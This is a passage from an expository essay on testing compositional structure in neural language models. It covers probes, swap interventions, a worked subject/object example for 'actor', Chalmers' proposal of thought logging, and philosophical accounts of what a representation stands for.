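Sutter and colleagues found directions like this in a real language model, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also tested a more plausible feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the carried one in sums such as 27 + 64. Swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map found, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the model evidently doesn't depend on those dimensions to add. With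 genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. For the carried one, however, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even if a network and an algorithm agree perfectly under corresponding interventions, this doesn't determine where the network represents each variable.

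### What each test rules out

Each method can fail in a different way, so researchers need a series of tests, each of which rules out an explanation that the earlier tests leave open.

The first test is to decode information from the network's representations. If a simple probe can identify "actor" from a sentence's vector, that information is present and not badly scrambled. But researchers have decoded properties that varied as random noise in the training data and were irrelevant to the task, so decoding can't show that a network uses the information.

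Researchers can then freeze the decoder and try it on new combinations, roles, sentence frames and languages. Success would rule out a decoder that has memorised particular sentences or that finds the second word instead of the subject. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that a probe's error in a new context depends on how closely a concept's directions in the two contexts align, and that they seldom align perfectly in realistic settings. A decoder for subjects may fail on objects because the network uses a different direction for each role, as a tensor product can. To allow for this, researchers can add one rule that converts subject representations into object representations, as long as they fit it to words that aren't in the test. Networks have passed parts of this test in existing studies, though mostly within one task or sentence frame at a time.

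Swapping one part of a representation for another tests whether the network uses that part. The swap should change every answer that depends on the part and leave other answers unchanged. Testing several questions makes it less likely that the swap works only through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, especially if researchers didn't use those questions to find the direction that represents the part. They should also compare the swap with random changes of the same size and check what happens when they delete the part. Anthropic tested several inferences with one edit by replacing France with China in Claude's representations, which changed Claude's answers to four different questions.

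Researchers can test whether a network's representations work like a phrase book by comparing two models of its activations. The phrase-book model gives each pair of word and role its own unrelated vector, while the compositional model gives each word one vector and uses the same rule for every word. On pairs used to fit both models, the phrase-book model will do at least as well, because it has more free parameters. But it has no basis for predicting withheld pairs, like those in the tests by McCoy and colleagues, so much better predictions from the compositional model rule it out. To show that the network itself can form new combinations, researchers must also keep some pairs out of its training data. This is rarely possible with large models, whose training data are mostly unknown, so Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that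 researchers train themselves.

If a probe, a fitted tensor product and an intervention all identified the same part, that would rule out faults peculiar to one method. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share an assumption, since several linear methods could misdescribe a curved representation in the same way. Researchers should also apply each method to a network with random weights. If a method finds the same parts there, it is not detecting anything the trained network has learned.

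### Testing "actor" as subject and object

Suppose researchers train a language model on text in which "actor" is often the subject but never the object, then test it on sentences such as "the chef will see the actor". If it handles these as well as sentences whose object is a noun it has seen in that position, such as "linguist", it has shown strong systematicity for "actor", and the researchers can then investigate why.

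Researchers first look for a rule that turns a noun's vector as subject into its vector as object, using nouns that occurred in both roles. In a network with two units, let "chef" be (1, 0) as subject and (0, 1) as object, and let "linguist" be (0, 1) as subject and (1, 0) as object. Swapping the two numbers works for both nouns. But some linear rule would fit any two independent vectors in two dimensions, so the rule has to be tested on a noun that wasn't used to fit it. If "actor" is (2, 1) as subject, it should be (1, 2) as object. An actual vector of (1.3, 1.6) would be 0.5 away from the prediction, while (−1, 0.5) would be 2.5 away and look unrelated. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so some linear rule would fit even several hundred nouns exactly, and researchers would have to restrict the rule to a few dimensions before fitting it.

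They would then apply the same rule to passives, questions and French translations. For the swap, they would take the difference between the representations of "linguist" and "actor" as subjects, convert it with the rule, and add it to the representation of the object. If the part has its expected effects, the model's answers should be that the chef will see the linguist, that the person seen studies language, and that the chef is still the one who sees.

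The table shows the results to expect from three kinds of network. In the phrase-book network, the vectors for "actor" in different roles are unrelated. In the family-resemblance network, they overlap without following an exact rule. The classical network uses the same constituent in every role.

| test | phrase-book | family-resemblance | classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| a probe trained on objects finds "actor" | yes | yes | yes |
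| the rule predicts "actor" as object | no better than an average noun | partly | closely |
| the rule works in passives, questions and French | no | less well in less similar sentences | yes |
| the swap changes the answers | unpredictably or not at all | as predicted for some questions | as predicted for all questions |
| the compositional model beats the phrase book on withheld pairs | no | yes, but with large errors | yes, with small errors |
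| the network understands "actor" as object | no | with some verbs | yes |

Decoding gives the same result in all three, so it can't settle the dispute. An exact tensor product network would also give every result in the last column, because one rule relates its vectors for "actor". The protocol therefore can't show whether a constituent has to be physically present in the whole, as Fodor and McLaughlin required.

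Real networks will probably fall between the columns, so researchers need to define "closely" and "partly" in advance. They can do this by running the protocol on artificial codes with interactions of known size. If the rule predicts "actor" poorly, they should also check whether the errors follow a pattern. For example, the representations of all objects might shift one way after "see" and another way after "hire". If a rule that includes the verb then predicts new nouns well, the effect of context is systematic and the network has a reusable part. If large errors remain and no simple rule can predict them, the family-resemblance description is more accurate.

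### From parts to propositions

Identifying the parts of a representation is not enough to establish what a model believes or desires. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability research should identify propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or desiring that something is the case. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The system's attitude to the proposition also matters, because predicting a war is very different from having the goal of starting one.

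Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which another system would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Current methods provide only pieces of such a log. Sparse autoencoders can list active concepts that nobody specified in advance, but they don't show how the concepts combine. Ordinary probes can detect a proposition, but researchers have to train a separate probe for each proposition and know when that proposition is true. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of the process that produced the answer.

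Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that uses compositional structure. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name the model has bound to which country. Together they can detect the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without a probe for that specific proposition. With 100 names and 100 countries, the same three probes could detect any of 10,000 propositions. This would be useful evidence for reusable parts, but Vegner and colleagues note that such propositions can't fully test systematicity because the subject and object can't change places (Italy can't live in Greg).

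A successful thought log, which records a system's propositional attitudes over time, would not by itself establish a language of thought. Chalmers thinks a system can have propositional attitudes even if its architecture isn't built around them, and that their contents can be more like maps than sentences. The log would support a language of thought only if the method that produced it depended on reusable parts in the model.

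### What a part stands for

Philosophers disagree about what more it would take for a state to have a particular meaning. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that is robust to small changes in conditions, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The tests for "actor" bear on all of these conditions. But Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, so a state that passes every test could still represent the word "actor" rather than people who act.

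Chalmers adds that information and use may not determine content, even combined with everything else inside the system. On the most popular theories, content also depends on the environment. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person's thoughts about water are about H₂O, while a duplicate on a planet with a different but similar liquid has thoughts about that liquid. No test of activations could distinguish the two. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment in the interpretation, or looking only for a narrower kind of content that depends on what is inside the system.

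Errors also make it hard to tell what a state represents. Suppose the state for "actor" is sometimes active when a text is about a film director. The model might be misrepresenting the director as an actor, or the state might correctly represent people who work in films. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that an algorithm which includes all of a network's mistakes will always describe the network more accurately than one that treats them as mistakes. To say that the network has misrepresented something, we may have to prefer the less accurate algorithm because it is simpler or explains more.

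Compositionality doesn't require a complete answer to these questions. The network's state for "actor" could stand for a word or for a kind of person, as long as it stands for the same thing as subject and as object. Even this depends on how we interpret the network, because the same activations would also fit an interpretation in which the state stands for a person when it is the subject and for a word when it is the object. The reason to reject that interpretation is that it adds an exception that explains nothing.
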